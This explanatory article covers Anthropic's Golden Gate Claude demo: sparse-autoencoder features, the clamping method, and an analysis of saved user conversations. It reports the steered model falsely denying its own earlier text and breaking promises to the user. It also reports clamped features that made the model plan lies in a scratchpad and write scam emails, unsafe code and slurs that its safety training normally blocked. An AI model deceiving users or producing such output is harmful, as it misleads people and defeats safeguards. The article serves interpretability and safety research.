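# Golden Gate Claude: what holding one feature active did to a deployed chat model

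## How one feature was held active in Claude 3 Sonnet

Golden Gate Claude was a version of the chat model Claude 3 Sonnet that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers to almost any question. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put it online for the public in May 2024 and withdrew it after 24 hours. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that accompanies mentions of the bridge, and held it at an artificially high value while the model ran. They did not retrain the model or instruct it to talk about the bridge.

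Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on 21 May 2024. It described how they had extracted millions of such patterns, which they call features, from Claude 3 Sonnet. They used the exact version of this medium-sized model that Anthropic was then offering to customers. In one example, they turned up the bridge feature and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. *Timeline of Claude*, an online chronology, dates the public demo to 23 May. In *Golden Gate Claude*, a weblog post of 24 May, Willison (2024) pointed readers to a small bridge icon in the Claude interface. He had asked for names for a pet pelican, and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

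Anthropic wrote in its release post that if a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If a user asked for a love story, it would write one about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The company warned that the model was only a research demonstration and might behave in "unexpected—even jarring—ways". Josh Batson, one of the paper's co-authors, told Hard Fork (2024), a New York Times podcast, that the team saw the release as a good way to make the research tangible.

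### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Claude 3 Sonnet is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from the vector and adds the result of its computation back. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. A token's activation at a given layer is the list of numbers in its vector at that layer.

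Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. A feed-forward network (often called an MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one and appends it to the text. It repeats the whole process for each token of the reply.

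To avoid recomputing every earlier token in every round, the model stores a key and a value for each one, at each layer, in the key-value cache. The key determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and the value is the information they draw. Changing a token's vector halfway up the stack also changes the keys and values stored for that token in the layers above, and later tokens use those changed keys and values.

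### A dictionary of features

A single number inside the model means very little by itself. Batson told Hard Fork that people once expected to find one neuron for code and another for cats, and he compared that mistake to asking what the letter C means in English. Combinations of numbers are meaningful, and researchers have to find out which ones.

Templeton and colleagues started from two assumptions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If both are right, it should be possible to write any activation as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns such a list from examples.

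The researchers first rescaled the activations so that their average squared length equals D, the number of dimensions in the residual stream. The SAE's encoder then computes a value for every feature i in the dictionary:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

Here x is the activation. The weights W^enc measure how far x points in the way that feature i responds to, the bias b^enc shifts the threshold, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. Most features come out at exactly zero. From the rest, the decoder rebuilds the activation as well as it can:

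$$\text{SAE}(\mathbf{x}) = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_F + \mathbf{m}$$

SAE(x) is the rebuilt activation, F is the number of features, each v is the direction that belongs to one feature, and m is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all these weights so as to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\text{loss}(\mathbf{x}) = \left|\mathbf{x} - \text{SAE}(\mathbf{x})\right|^2 + \lambda\left( f_1(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{v}_1| + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,|\mathbf{v}_F| \right)$$

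The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum after λ penalizes feature activity, so a reconstruction that uses few features is penalized less than one that uses many. The penalty includes the length of each direction, |v|, because training could otherwise shrink the values f and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The researchers set λ to 5.

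Anthropic's researchers trained the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream halfway up the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The residual stream is also narrower than the feed-forward layers, so training took less compute. It adds up the output of all the layers below, which partly avoids the problem that a model may spread one feature over several layers. Anthropic did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so the public description is no more exact than "halfway".

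The three dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. In each, fewer than 300 features on average had a value above zero on a given token, which is less than one in 100,000 for the largest dictionary. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% that the researchers had to handle separately when they edited activations.

Many entries in the larger dictionaries were useless, including about 65% of the features in the largest one, which never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. That left roughly 12 million live features. This explains why the podcasts give different counts. Kevin Roose of Hard Fork spoke of about 10 million features. A year later, Batson spoke of 30 million in *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025), a What's Your Problem? episode.

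Templeton and colleagues tested whether the SAE had only relabelled the model's neurons. They compared a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the layers below. For 82% of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

### What the bridge feature responds to

The feature behind the demo is labeled 34M/31164353, meaning number 31,164,353 in the dictionary of about 34 million features. These labels don't describe what a feature represents, so the researchers had to read the passages that activate it and work out what they have in common.

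At high activation values, the passages are essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. At lower values they also include other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, tourist attractions and monuments elsewhere. To check this, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate how well each of roughly 1,000 activating examples fitted the proposed description. The strongly activating examples all received high ratings, and the ratings fell as activation weakened.

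The researchers offer three possible reasons why the feature is less specific when it is weakly active. The strength of the activation may reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is present. The feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas. Or the dictionary may be imperfect, so that features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Their data don't distinguish between these explanations, but this matters less for the demo because the researchers were going to set the feature far above its weak range.

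The feature responds to the bridge even when the English name is absent. After the researchers removed any English in parentheses, it was the most active feature, on average, over the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, including Russian and Vietnamese. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained no images. Batson told Hard Fork that it responds to a description of crossing the water from San Francisco to Marin that never names the bridge. It is less certain whether the feature responds to every mention of the bridge. Templeton and colleagues say this was hard to measure because it would take an unbiased supply of text about the bridge, and they treat the Wikipedia test as only a basic check.

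Dictionary size affects how narrow a feature is. The smallest dictionary has a feature for popular tourist attractions, which covers the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. A single "San Francisco" feature in that dictionary corresponds to eleven narrower ones in the largest. Turning up the tourist-attraction feature would presumably have produced a rather different demo.

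### Setting the value by hand

All of this shows when the feature is active, but not whether it affects the output. A feature could be active whenever the bridge comes up and still have no influence on the next word. To test for an effect, the researchers set the feature to a value they chose, regardless of the text, and watched the output. This is called clamping. It is a form of activation steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour.

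The method follows from the decoder formula. Let d_k be the direction of the bridge feature, scaled to length one, and a_k(x) the feature's current value on that scale. The SAE's reconstruction of an activation x is a sum that contains the term a_k(x)d_k. Because the reconstruction is imperfect, the researchers wrote the activation as two parts:

$$\mathbf{x} = \text{SAE}(\mathbf{x}) + \text{error}(\mathbf{x})$$

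They then swapped the feature's current value for a target value c inside the reconstruction and left the error part alone. In the sum, this removes a_k(x)d_k and puts c·d_k in its place:

$$\text{SAE}'(\mathbf{x}) = \text{SAE}(\mathbf{x}) + \left(c - a_k(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_k$$

Adding the unchanged error back gives the new activation, which the layers above receive instead of the original:

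$$\mathbf{x}' = \text{SAE}'(\mathbf{x}) + \text{error}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - a_k(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_k$$

The clamp therefore adds a step along one direction to the original activation, and the length of the step is the feature's target value minus its current value. Whatever the dictionary fails to capture passes through unchanged. If the researchers had passed only the SAE's reconstruction to later layers, they would have lost up to a third of the variance on every token, and that loss, rather than the bridge feature, might have caused any odd behaviour.

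As an example with invented numbers, suppose the highest value the bridge feature ever reaches naturally is 8, and the researchers set the target at ten times that, 80. The feature's current value is 6 on a token from a sentence about the bridge and 0 on a token from a sentence about soup.

| | Token about the bridge | Token about soup |
|---|---|---|
| Natural value | 6 | 0 |
| Step that the clamp adds | 74 | 80 |
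| Value after clamping to 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Value after adding a fixed 80 | 86 | 80 |

After the clamp, the feature is at 80 on both tokens, so its value no longer indicates which sentence is about the bridge. The rest of the activation still does, because the soup token keeps its soup features. Later layers receive those features together with a very strongly active bridge feature.

The step also moves the activation along the directions of neighbouring features, because these are not at right angles to the bridge direction. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the bridge feature. If the cosine between the bridge and Alcatraz directions were 0.3 (another invented figure), a step of 80 along the bridge direction would also move the activation 24 along the Alcatraz direction.

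The researchers' appendix says they applied the edit "for every model input, and at every token position", which covers the user's question as well as the model's reply. By the time the upper layers process a question about soup, each word of that question already has the bridge added to it. A developer could instead steer only the prompt or only the answer, and dlouapre, who built an open imitation of the demo with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Eiffel Tower, lists both as experiments still to try.

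### Clamping compared with adding a fixed vector

Most work on activation steering uses a simpler operation, which multiplies a chosen vector by a constant and adds it to every activation. The bottom row of the table shows the result. Where the feature is naturally at zero, as it is on nearly all text, adding 80 has the same effect as clamping to 80. The two methods differ only on tokens that already concern the bridge, where adding 80 raises the feature to 80 above its natural value instead of setting it to 80.

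The choice between clamping and adding can matter more at lower targets. The two methods can differ by at most a tenth of the target when it is ten times the natural maximum, but by up to half when it is twice the maximum. dlouapre found that the best setting for the Eiffel Tower feature was about twice its maximum. At that setting, clamping produced more references to the tower than adding did, with no loss in the other measures. AxBench, a 2025 comparison of steering methods by Wu and colleagues, had found the reverse on Google's Gemma models. dlouapre suggests that the different model or concept may explain the discrepancy.

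There are two possible explanations for the Llama result, and dlouapre has tested neither. Clamping may stop the feature from rising too high once the model has begun to write about the tower, or it may offset other features that suppress the tower concept. The formula gives some reason to prefer the first explanation. An SAE feature's natural value is never below zero, so clamping it to 80 never pushes harder than adding 80, and on some tokens it pushes less. If dlouapre's clamp worked like Anthropic's, a stronger push at that layer cannot explain the extra mentions of the tower.

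In Anthropic's paper, Templeton and colleagues also compared clamping features with adding steering vectors. They took seven cases in which clamping a feature had worked, and for each they built a steering vector from a handful of examples by subtracting the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. Adding these vectors worked about as well in two cases and failed to steer the model usefully in the other five. The result is evidence about how to find a good direction from few examples, but hardly any evidence about whether to clamp or add, because the directions differed as well as the operation. They say that with more examples such vectors might do as well as features or better.

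### The strength of the published example and of the demo

Templeton and colleagues give clamp values as multiples of the highest value a feature reached over the SAE's training data. In the paper's bridge example, they clamped the feature to ten times its maximum. Batson said on Hard Fork that when the team asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the bridge instead of giving its normal answer that it has no physical form.

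No text in the training data produced a value as high as ten times the maximum. The researchers report that they usually had to leave the natural range to get interesting results, and they typically worked between −10 and 10 times the maximum. The encoder never outputs a negative value, but the clamp can still use one, which moves the activation the opposite way along the feature's direction. The researchers suspect that natural values do so little because a concept normally activates several related features together, whereas the clamp raises only one, which then needs a higher value to compensate for the others. Far more extreme values make the model repeat a single token.

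Anthropic does not seem to have published the feature strength used in the public demo, which may have differed from the paper's ten times the maximum. The paper came out before the demo and covers only its own examples. In the release post, Anthropic described turning up the strength of the feature and referred readers to the paper, but gave no number. That reference makes it fairly safe to infer that the demo used the paper's clamping procedure. dlouapre also concluded that not all of the demo's details are public.

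Batson has described the setting in two interviews. On Hard Fork, a week after the release, he said the team had set the feature high enough that the bridge kept coming up, but not so high that the model would only repeat the word "bridge". On What's Your Problem? in June 2025, he said the model was "always twenty percent thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge".

That percentage cannbe converted into a clamp value. It is unlikely to mean a fifth of the feature's natural maximum, because that is well within the range where the researchers usually saw little effect. If it meant a fifth of the whole activation, the conversion would require the typical length of an activation in Claude 3 Sonnet, which depends on the undisclosed width of the residual stream. Batson was most likely speaking loosely to a general audience.

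The missing width also makes the paper's figure of "ten times the maximum" harder to interpret. The figure is relative to the bridge feature's own maximum, so it doesn't show how large the step was compared with the rest of the activation. In the Llama model, where anyone can measure both, dlouapre found that a step of about twice the feature's maximum was already roughly half the length of a typical activation at that layer. The same multiple may therefore be a very different intervention in another model.

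### Clamping compared with instructions and retraining

A more familiar way to make a chatbot talk about a bridge is to write a system prompt, a block of text that goes in front of every conversation, telling the model to bring up the bridge or play the part of it. The prompt changes the model's activations, but only through the model's own processing of the text. With the clamp, researchers add a term for the bridge directly to the activations partway through the model's layers, even when a user asks about soup and nothing in the conversation mentions a bridge.

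On Hard Fork, Roose suggested to Batson that custom instructions in ChatGPT could have produced a very similar answer to the question about physical form. Batson did not dispute this. He said the difference was like that between asking someone to move an arm and making the muscle twitch with an electric shock. If stimulating a nerve moves the arm, one can be fairly confident that the nerve controls it. An instruction would not have provided such evidence about the feature, however well the model followed it.

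Instructing a model to mention a landmark works better than steering it to do so. dlouapre compared a steered Llama with an unsteered one whose system prompt required a reference to the Eiffel Tower in every response. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the tower, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. On a combined score that penalizes failure on any of the three, the prompted model got 1.67 and the steered model 0.44. The gap may have been narrower for Claude 3 Sonnet, because the steered Llama was probably far smaller and used simple addition, without dlouapre's later refinements.

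Fine-tuning, the other familiar method, trains the model further on chosen examples, such as thousands of replies that mention the bridge. This alters the weights, the fixed numbers that the model applies to every text. Anthropic objected that fine-tuning uses a new black box to modify the behaviour of the old one, since nobody chooses which internal changes the training makes. It called the clamp "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The formula supports that description in a narrow sense, because the researchers chose one direction in one layer and knew exactly what they were adding, but it can't show whether the effects in later layers were equally contained.

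Golden Gate Claude had the same weights as the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet, and Anthropic only had to stop adding the extra term to turn it back into that model. Willison described the demo as boosting "the weight" of a feature during inference (while the model runs), which is reasonable in the everyday sense of "weight" but not in the technical sense.

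## What the model said across whole conversations

Anthropic does not seem to have published a log of the demo's conversations. The surviving record consists of text that users copied while the demo was online and descriptions by people who tried it. It includes only one long conversation, which is the main evidence of how the model answered once the conversation turned to its own talk of the bridge.

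### The surviving record

Anthropic's own examples are the best known but the least useful. In the release post, the company predicted what users would see but didn't quote any replies. Besides the advice on spending ten dollars and the love story about a car, it wrote that the model, if asked what it imagined it looked like, would "likely" say that it looked like the Golden Gate Bridge. These predictions are probably accurate, since anyone with access could have checked them that day, but they cover only the first answer to a question. Anthropic also wrote that the model would mention the bridge in reply to "most queries", without saying how many queries anyone had tried.

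In one reply that Willison saved, the model suggested "Golden Gate" as a name for his pelican, citing the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables". He also saved a whole recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. It is laid out like a normal recipe, with measured ingredients and seven numbered steps, but contains no pretzels. The first ingredient is a box of Golden Gate Bridge baked bricks, "or other bricks if unavailable", and the third is a gallon of seawater. In step four the cook crosses the bridge by hot air balloon or helicopter, and in step six the cook wipes away the fog and pours warm chocolate over the bridge. The model did not comment on any of this. Willison had asked only for a really tasty recipe and had set no rule about bridges, so the reply shows how far the content could drift when the user did nothing to resist it.

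Other users mostly left opinions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024) collects reactions to the demo, and most are delighted. One user, Jskf, complained that the setting broke the model too much, because the model misread questions as well as steering towards the bridge, and wanted a slider to control the clamped value. The complaint is plausible, but Jskf included no conversation to check it against.

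The long conversation comes from *golden gate claude, round 1*, a page that riceissa (2024), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved on 24 May 2024. It contains fifteen replies from the model and fourteen messages from the user, but not the message that prompted the first reply. Every reply except the last has a notice under it that users should not expect "reasonable" responses. An identical notice follows the recipe in Willison's copy, which is a good sign that the text is genuine. The title suggests there were further rounds.

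### One user's attempt to change the subject

In its first reply, the model welcomed the user to the Golden Gate Bridge and described a clear spring day with people out walking, running and taking photos. When the user asked who it was, it said it was Claude, created by Anthropic, and that it was particularly fascinated by the bridge. It also said that it had no physical form and lived in the cloud as computer code, so it did not always claim to be the bridge.

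The user then asked why it was obsessed. The model answered that it wasn't, that it had no "personal fixation", and that its role was to provide information about notable landmarks. The user asked why it kept mentioning the bridge. The model replied "You're absolutely right" but then denied what the user had said, while offering to stop. It claimed that its first response had not mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge and had only described views of "the iconic bridge". It also claimed that, when the user asked who it was, it had decided to be whimsical and pretend to be in San Francisco. Neither claim matches the earlier text. The first response names the bridge in its second sentence, and the second response places the model in the cloud.

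The user proposed a game in which the model could not mention San Francisco or the Golden Gate Bridge for its next ten responses. The model agreed to avoid "the iconic San Francisco bridge" and suggested playing with other landmarks instead. The user refused because this bridge was the point of the game. The model agreed again and said it would have to leave out obvious references to San Francisco's iconic bridge.

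The user then asked the model how it was doing. It wrote that it had been a bit concerned about the low-hanging fog that morning but that the skies had cleared, and it mentioned the feeling of marine winds blowing through "the bay area". This is the only one of the fifteen replies that names neither the bridge nor San Francisco. Next, the user asked "who are you?" again, and the model replied that it could digitally recreate "the iconic San Francisco landmarks". It ended that reply with "Let me try to say this without mentioning the massive bridge this time!"

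The user told the model that it had lost. The model agreed at once and said that it couldn't resist mentioning the city. It then said that it would stop trying to avoid the subject and that it would be "more obedient going forward", two aims that seem incompatible.

The second round was shorter. The model promised to be extra careful, but when the user asked where it was located, it said it couldn't answer because that would involve discussing the iconic bridge. It then mentioned a bright orange color and churning fog, and called these hints that it was not anywhere near San Francisco. When the user asked why it was mentioning San Francisco, it replied that it had not mentioned the city in this round. The user declared a second loss and tightened the rule, barring the model from naming the city even to say it was somewhere else. The model said that it had clearly lost, that avoiding the bridge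 was "harder than I expected", and that this time it would mention neither the bridge nor the city.

In the third round, the user again asked the model where it was. The model described the Pacific coastline for two sentences, with salty mist and cargo ships drifting by, then wrote in the third that the Golden Gate Bridge "rises majestically into the air" to the west. It finished the description without commenting on its mention of the bridge. When the user pointed this out, the model wrote that it laughed heartily and that it clearly could not resist, and added of the bridge, "I suppose I should embrace it!"

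The model named the bridge or the city in fourteen of its fifteen replies, but that figure exaggerates the effect of the clamp. Eight of the fourteen came just after the user had used one of the names, and any chatbot would repeat a name when asked why it keeps using it. A fairer sample is the four neutral questions the user asked during a round: how the model was, who it was, and twice where it was. The model named the bridge or the city in three of those answers and alluded to the bay in the other.

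The wording is also oddly uniform. "Iconic" occurs in eleven of the fifteen replies, as well as in Willison's pelican name and pretzel recipe. The clamp seems to have made the model both mention the bridge and use the vocabulary of travel brochures, although an ordinary model writing about a landmark might well use "iconic" too.

### Five ways of responding to the drift

The replies about the bridge habit fall into five kinds, though some replies fit more than one. The kinds differ a good deal in how much they reveal about the model. The table numbers the replies from 1 to 15.

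| Kind of response | Replies | What the user had just written |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 3, 4, 12 | A question asking why the model was obsessed or kept mentioning the subject |
| Admission | 9, 13, 15 | A statement that the model had just broken the rule |
| Promise or offer to stop | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13 | Usually an invitation to play or a statement that the model had lost |
| Partial avoidance | 7, 8, 11, 14 | A neutral question during a round |
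| Giving up | 9, 15 | A statement that the model had just broken the rule |

The model's denials and admissions followed the user's phrasing. It denied the habit all three times the user asked why, and agreed all three times the user said it had lapsed. It did both about the same lapse, writing "San Francisco" in reply 11, denying it in reply 12, and admitting it in reply 13. The words were in the conversation throughout, and the only change was that the user went from asking about the lapse to stating that it had happened and setting a stricter rule.

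This makes the admissions poor evidence that the model was checking its own text. A model that tends to accept whatever the user asserts would have made the same three admissions without needing to look back at reply 11. The model may instead have recognized its habit only gradually, as the mentions piled up. The order of the replies counts against this, because the denial in reply 12 comes after the admission in reply 9. Still, these are only six replies from one conversation, and the user became more insistent as the game went on.

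Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a post about whether models can detect changes to their own activations, says that the model did not seem to be aware of its obsession until it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly. But in riceissa's conversation, the model had named the bridge in every response by the fourth reply and still denied doing so. Anthropic's researchers may have based their view on other conversations, since they presumably saw many more than the public did, but the post doesn't identify any.

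The promises are even weaker evidence. The model only had to restate a rule the user had just written. In the first round it kept the rule for one answer to a neutral question, and in the second and third rounds it broke the rule in its next reply.

Where the model partly avoided the bridge, the user's instruction seems to have changed which words it chose. The clamp was active throughout the reply about fog, but the names did not appear. In reply 14, the model wrote two sentences about the coast before it mentioned the bridge. If the instruction had had no influence, the name would probably have appeared sooner.

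Those replies have two other possible explanations. The bridge feature also responds to descriptions that never name the bridge, so forcing it high may produce mentions of fog and orange paint as readily as the name. The hints would then be an ordinary effect of the clamp, not a sign of restraint. Any player might also give hints, because talking around the forbidden word is most of the fun of the game. Someone could have distinguished between these explanations by asking the clamped model the same neutral questions many times, with and without the rule, and counting how often the name appeared.

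The final "I suppose I should embrace it!" reads like a surrender after a long struggle, but it may not have lasted. The model had already given up once, in reply 9, and agreed to play again as soon as the user suggested it. The conversation ends after reply 15, before the second surrender could be tested. The line also suits the tone of the exchange, since the user had set up a comic contest and the model thanked them for "the fun challenge" and played the cheerful loser.

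### Corrections that no user asked for

In riceissa's conversation, every admission comes after the user has complained. Stopping mid-reply and starting again before anyone objected would be stronger evidence of noticing, and one published example fits that description.

Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, a news article about Anthropic's later research on introspection, describes a user who asked for an apple pie recipe and told the model to leave out the bridge. The model gave a few correct steps, then wrote that after 30 minutes of baking the "iconic orange bridge" would come into view, along with the San Francisco shoreline. After a paragraph break it continued, "Whoops, let me start over…" In the last passage the article quotes, the model wrote that it had no valid way to picture making an apple pie without the Golden Gate Bridge, because the two "don't actually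 go together".

The model wrote "Whoops" directly after the sentence that broke the rule, with no new message from the user. Nothing in riceissa's conversation matches this. In reply 14 of the avoidance game, the model made much the same mistake, also under an explicit rule, and carried on describing the scenery. The closest example in riceissa's text is at the end of reply 8, where the model said it would try again without mentioning the bridge, but it did not acknowledge its mistake and did not try again.

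The apple pie case also has weaknesses. The user had ruled out the bridge in advance, so the model had a written instruction to check its text against. Without one, it might not have objected to the same sentence. It had no such instruction for Willison's pretzel recipe, and there it never objected to sentences that were much stranger. The article doesn't name the user and quotes only parts of the exchange. There is an ellipsis after "start over", so a reader can't tell whether a second recipe followed or, if it did, whether it mentioned bridges. The last quoted passage suggests that the model ended by declaring the task impossible, in which case it recognized its failure but didn't recover from it.

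No other checkable conversation with the demo appears to contain an unprompted correction. The one reported case is second-hand, and the three admissions in riceissa's text all came after the user had pointed out the lapse. In most documented cases, then, the user noticed first. This fits Transformer's report that the modified model mostly seemed unaware of its own strangeness and only occasionally hinted at anything like self-awareness.

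### A diagnosis by another model

In *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic*, a blog post from the week after the demo, a writer at the University of California, San Francisco's NeuroAI Lab tried to describe the replies in clinical terms. The writer selected exchanges with Golden Gate Claude, some their own and some from X, and presented them to Claude 3 Opus as an interview between a neurologist and a patient with dementia. They then asked Opus to predict a diagnosis.

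Opus listed confabulation (producing false memories or beliefs), perseveration (returning to one subject when the conversation has moved on), and a "lack of insight". It also wrote that the patient often used wrong words with related meanings, while grammar and fluency were intact. It suggested two forms of dementia as possible diagnoses: the behavioral variant of frontotemporal dementia and the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia.

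Opus explained the third symptom, lack of insight, as a failure to recognize one's own identity as an AI, together with a belief in having the bridge as a physical body. It did not say whether the patient noticed the repetition, so the symptom does not contradict the apple pie case. The evidence on identity is mixed. In riceissa's conversation the model twice gave its name, said that Anthropic had made it, and said that it had no physical form. Confabulation is the symptom from Opus's list that best fits this conversation, because in reply 4 the model invented an account of what it had written minutes earlier.

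The exercise was a weak test. The writer had told Opus that the patient had dementia, so Opus was almost bound to list dementia symptoms. The writer had also selected the examples. A fairer version would have given Opus a mixture of clamped and ordinary replies without labeling them or mentioning a disease.

### The feature for hatred and slurs

Claude 3 Sonnet also reacted to its own output when Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic clamped a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, twice the multiple they used for the bridge feature in their paper. The model alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. In the published excerpt, it called its own text hate speech from a "deplorable bot" and wrote that it was clearly biased and "should be eliminated from the internet".

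The researchers called this "unnerving", partly because of the offensive content and partly because the self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts". They stressed that the model would not necessarily say racist things in normal operation, and that the clamp in some sense forced it to do something it had been trained to strongly resist.

They describe the self-condemnation as a response to the abuse the model had just written, with no user complaint in between. That makes it better evidence of an unprompted reaction than anything in riceissa's conversation. But the model then went back to the abuse, much as Golden Gate Claude went back to the bridge after each promise.

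The training that the researchers mention may explain why the model alternated between abuse and disgust. Anthropic had trained Claude to reject hate speech, so a page of it in the model's own reply would trigger that rejection, and the clamp would then push the next sentences back towards abuse. Mowshowitz took roughly this view, saying that he had not instinctively predicted the alternation but that it made sense given how features work and the kind of fine-tuning the model had received. Claude probably had no comparable training against mentioning the bridge, since there is no reason to train a chatbot to avoid landmarks. This could be why the model reacted with a cheerful "Oops!" to mentioning the bridge but with disgust to its own slurs.

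But the self-condemnation may have a simpler explanation. Calling oneself deplorable and fit to be eliminated is close in tone to the abuse, and a model pushed hard towards hatred by the clamped feature might direct some of that hatred at itself. Both halves of the alternation would then come from the clamp, and there would be no conflict. The published excerpt is a single example with parts left out, so it isn't enough to show which explanation is right. Clamping the same feature in a version of the model without the safety training would help, because the condemnation should disappear if the training was its source.

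### Limits of the record

People chose which of these conversations to share, and they had more reason to post a recipe that called for bridge bricks, or a reply in which the model seemed to catch itself, than a recipe that mentioned a bridge once. The surviving examples therefore probably exaggerate both the drift toward the bridge and the model's apparent noticing of it. We don't know which they exaggerate more, so we can't use them to estimate even roughly how often drift led to noticing.

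Mowshowitz raised a similar worry about the paper's examples, asking how much of the paper was a demonstration and how much showed typical results. He quoted the researcher Stephen Casper, who accused Anthropic's team of showing off cherry-picked examples. One of the paper's authors assured Mowshowitz that they had not done so, and he took the publication of 3,000 randomly chosen features as support. Those features let readers judge whether a typical feature has a clear meaning, but they don't show what a clamped model typically says to users.

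Calculating a rate of self-correction would require a complete set of conversations, a count of the replies in which the model drifted, and a count of those in which it corrected itself before the user wrote again. Anthropic may have been able to make those counts, but outsiders have only the shared fragments. One long conversation can't replace those counts, because a chat model's replies normally vary even when the user types the same words.

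The record also lacks a control, meaning the same conversations with the clamp switched off. The closest substitute is a passage reproduced in a chat thread, *Ladies and gentlemen, Golden Gate Claude*, apparently from Anthropic's announcement of the research. It covers a single question, about Claude's physical form, and compares the clamped model's claim to be the bridge with the kind of answer Claude usually gives. The comparison is convincing about the bridge claim, but it includes no lapse, complaint or promise. Later researchers did run controls on other models, and *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports no self-corrections in 7,892 trials with steering off.

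A basic control for the demo would have been easy to run, since Anthropic was offering the ordinary Claude 3 Sonnet to customers at the same time. A user could have pasted riceissa's fourteen messages into it and compared the replies. An ordinary chatbot might also apologize and promise to do better when a user says it has lost a game. Nobody appears to have made the comparison, so it is unknown how much of the apologizing, promising and joking came from the clamp and how much was the way Claude 3 Sonnet normally talked.

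## Three views of what the demonstration shows

The clamp changed what Claude 3 Sonnet wrote, but the conversations don't establish what kind of change it was. The clamp may have redirected the model, much as a new instruction would have. It may have changed only the subject matter, so that the model still did what users asked but mentioned the bridge in every answer. Or the user's request may have stayed active inside the model and competed with the clamp, which would explain why the model sometimes tried to stop writing about the bridge.

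Anthropic came close to arguing for the redirection view in its own words. Nobody seems to have set out either of the other two views in full, so both are reconstructed from remarks people made about narrower points.

### Redirection by an edit inside the model

Anthropic called the clamp a precise change to the model's activations. At the end of its release post, it wrote that the same techniques could change the strength of features related to dangerous computer code, criminal activity or deception, and that with further research this could help make models safer. The reasoning is that if researchers can change a model's behaviour by finding the internal pattern that goes with a concept and setting it by hand, they have a way to control the model that does not depend on it obeying an instruction.

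Several of Templeton and colleagues' other examples support this argument better than the bridge does, because they concern what the model does more than what it talks about. The researchers write that steering can modify a model's "demeanor, preferences, stated goals, and biases". When they clamped a feature for unsafe code to five times its maximum, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw; the ordinary model did not. When they clamped a secrecy feature to the same multiple, the model planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user. Clamping a scam-email feature could make it write a scam email, which its safety training normally prevented.

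One example goes further than these, because the edit seems to have changed how the model interpreted its task. A feature in the smallest dictionary responds to the names of functions that add numbers. When the researchers clamped it on code unrelated to addition, the model behaved as if the code called for an addition.

The researchers also used clamping to get a more honest answer. When a user asks the model to forget a word, it normally claims to have done so, although a transformer can't forget a word that is still in the conversation. The researchers found that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this reply. When they clamped that feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

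Anthropic's hopes for safety depend on edits like this last one. But each edit is a single published example, and the researchers caution that they have not shown any feature to be useful for safety. Also, a model's "stated goals" are only the goals its output describes.

Davidad, an AI safety researcher who had been optimistic about steering for over a year, thought the bridge example was fun but pointed people to the others. He predicted that within a few years steering would matter as much as system prompts or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching documents and adding them to the prompt. This is a strong prediction, because a system prompt can give a model a job for a whole conversation. In dlouapre's Llama experiment, a prompt easily beat steering at getting the model to mention a landmark. The model was small, but steering ought to be good at this kind of task, so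 the result counts a little against Davidad's prediction.

### Wentworth's proposal to retarget a search

The most ambitious version of redirection comes from John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), which argued that researchers with good enough interpretability tools could set an AI system's goal directly. He called this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". He was writing about future systems, two years before the Golden Gate Claude demo, but his proposal spells out what fully redirecting a model would take.

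The proposal assumes that an AI system will form internal concepts similar to the ones people use, and that it contains a general-purpose search process, which works out how to reach whatever target it receives. In a satellite navigation unit, for example, the driver can change the destination and the same planner finds a new route on the same map. Researchers would find the system's concept for the target they want, such as "what the user intends", then locate the search process and rewire it, or set its input, so that it aims at that concept.

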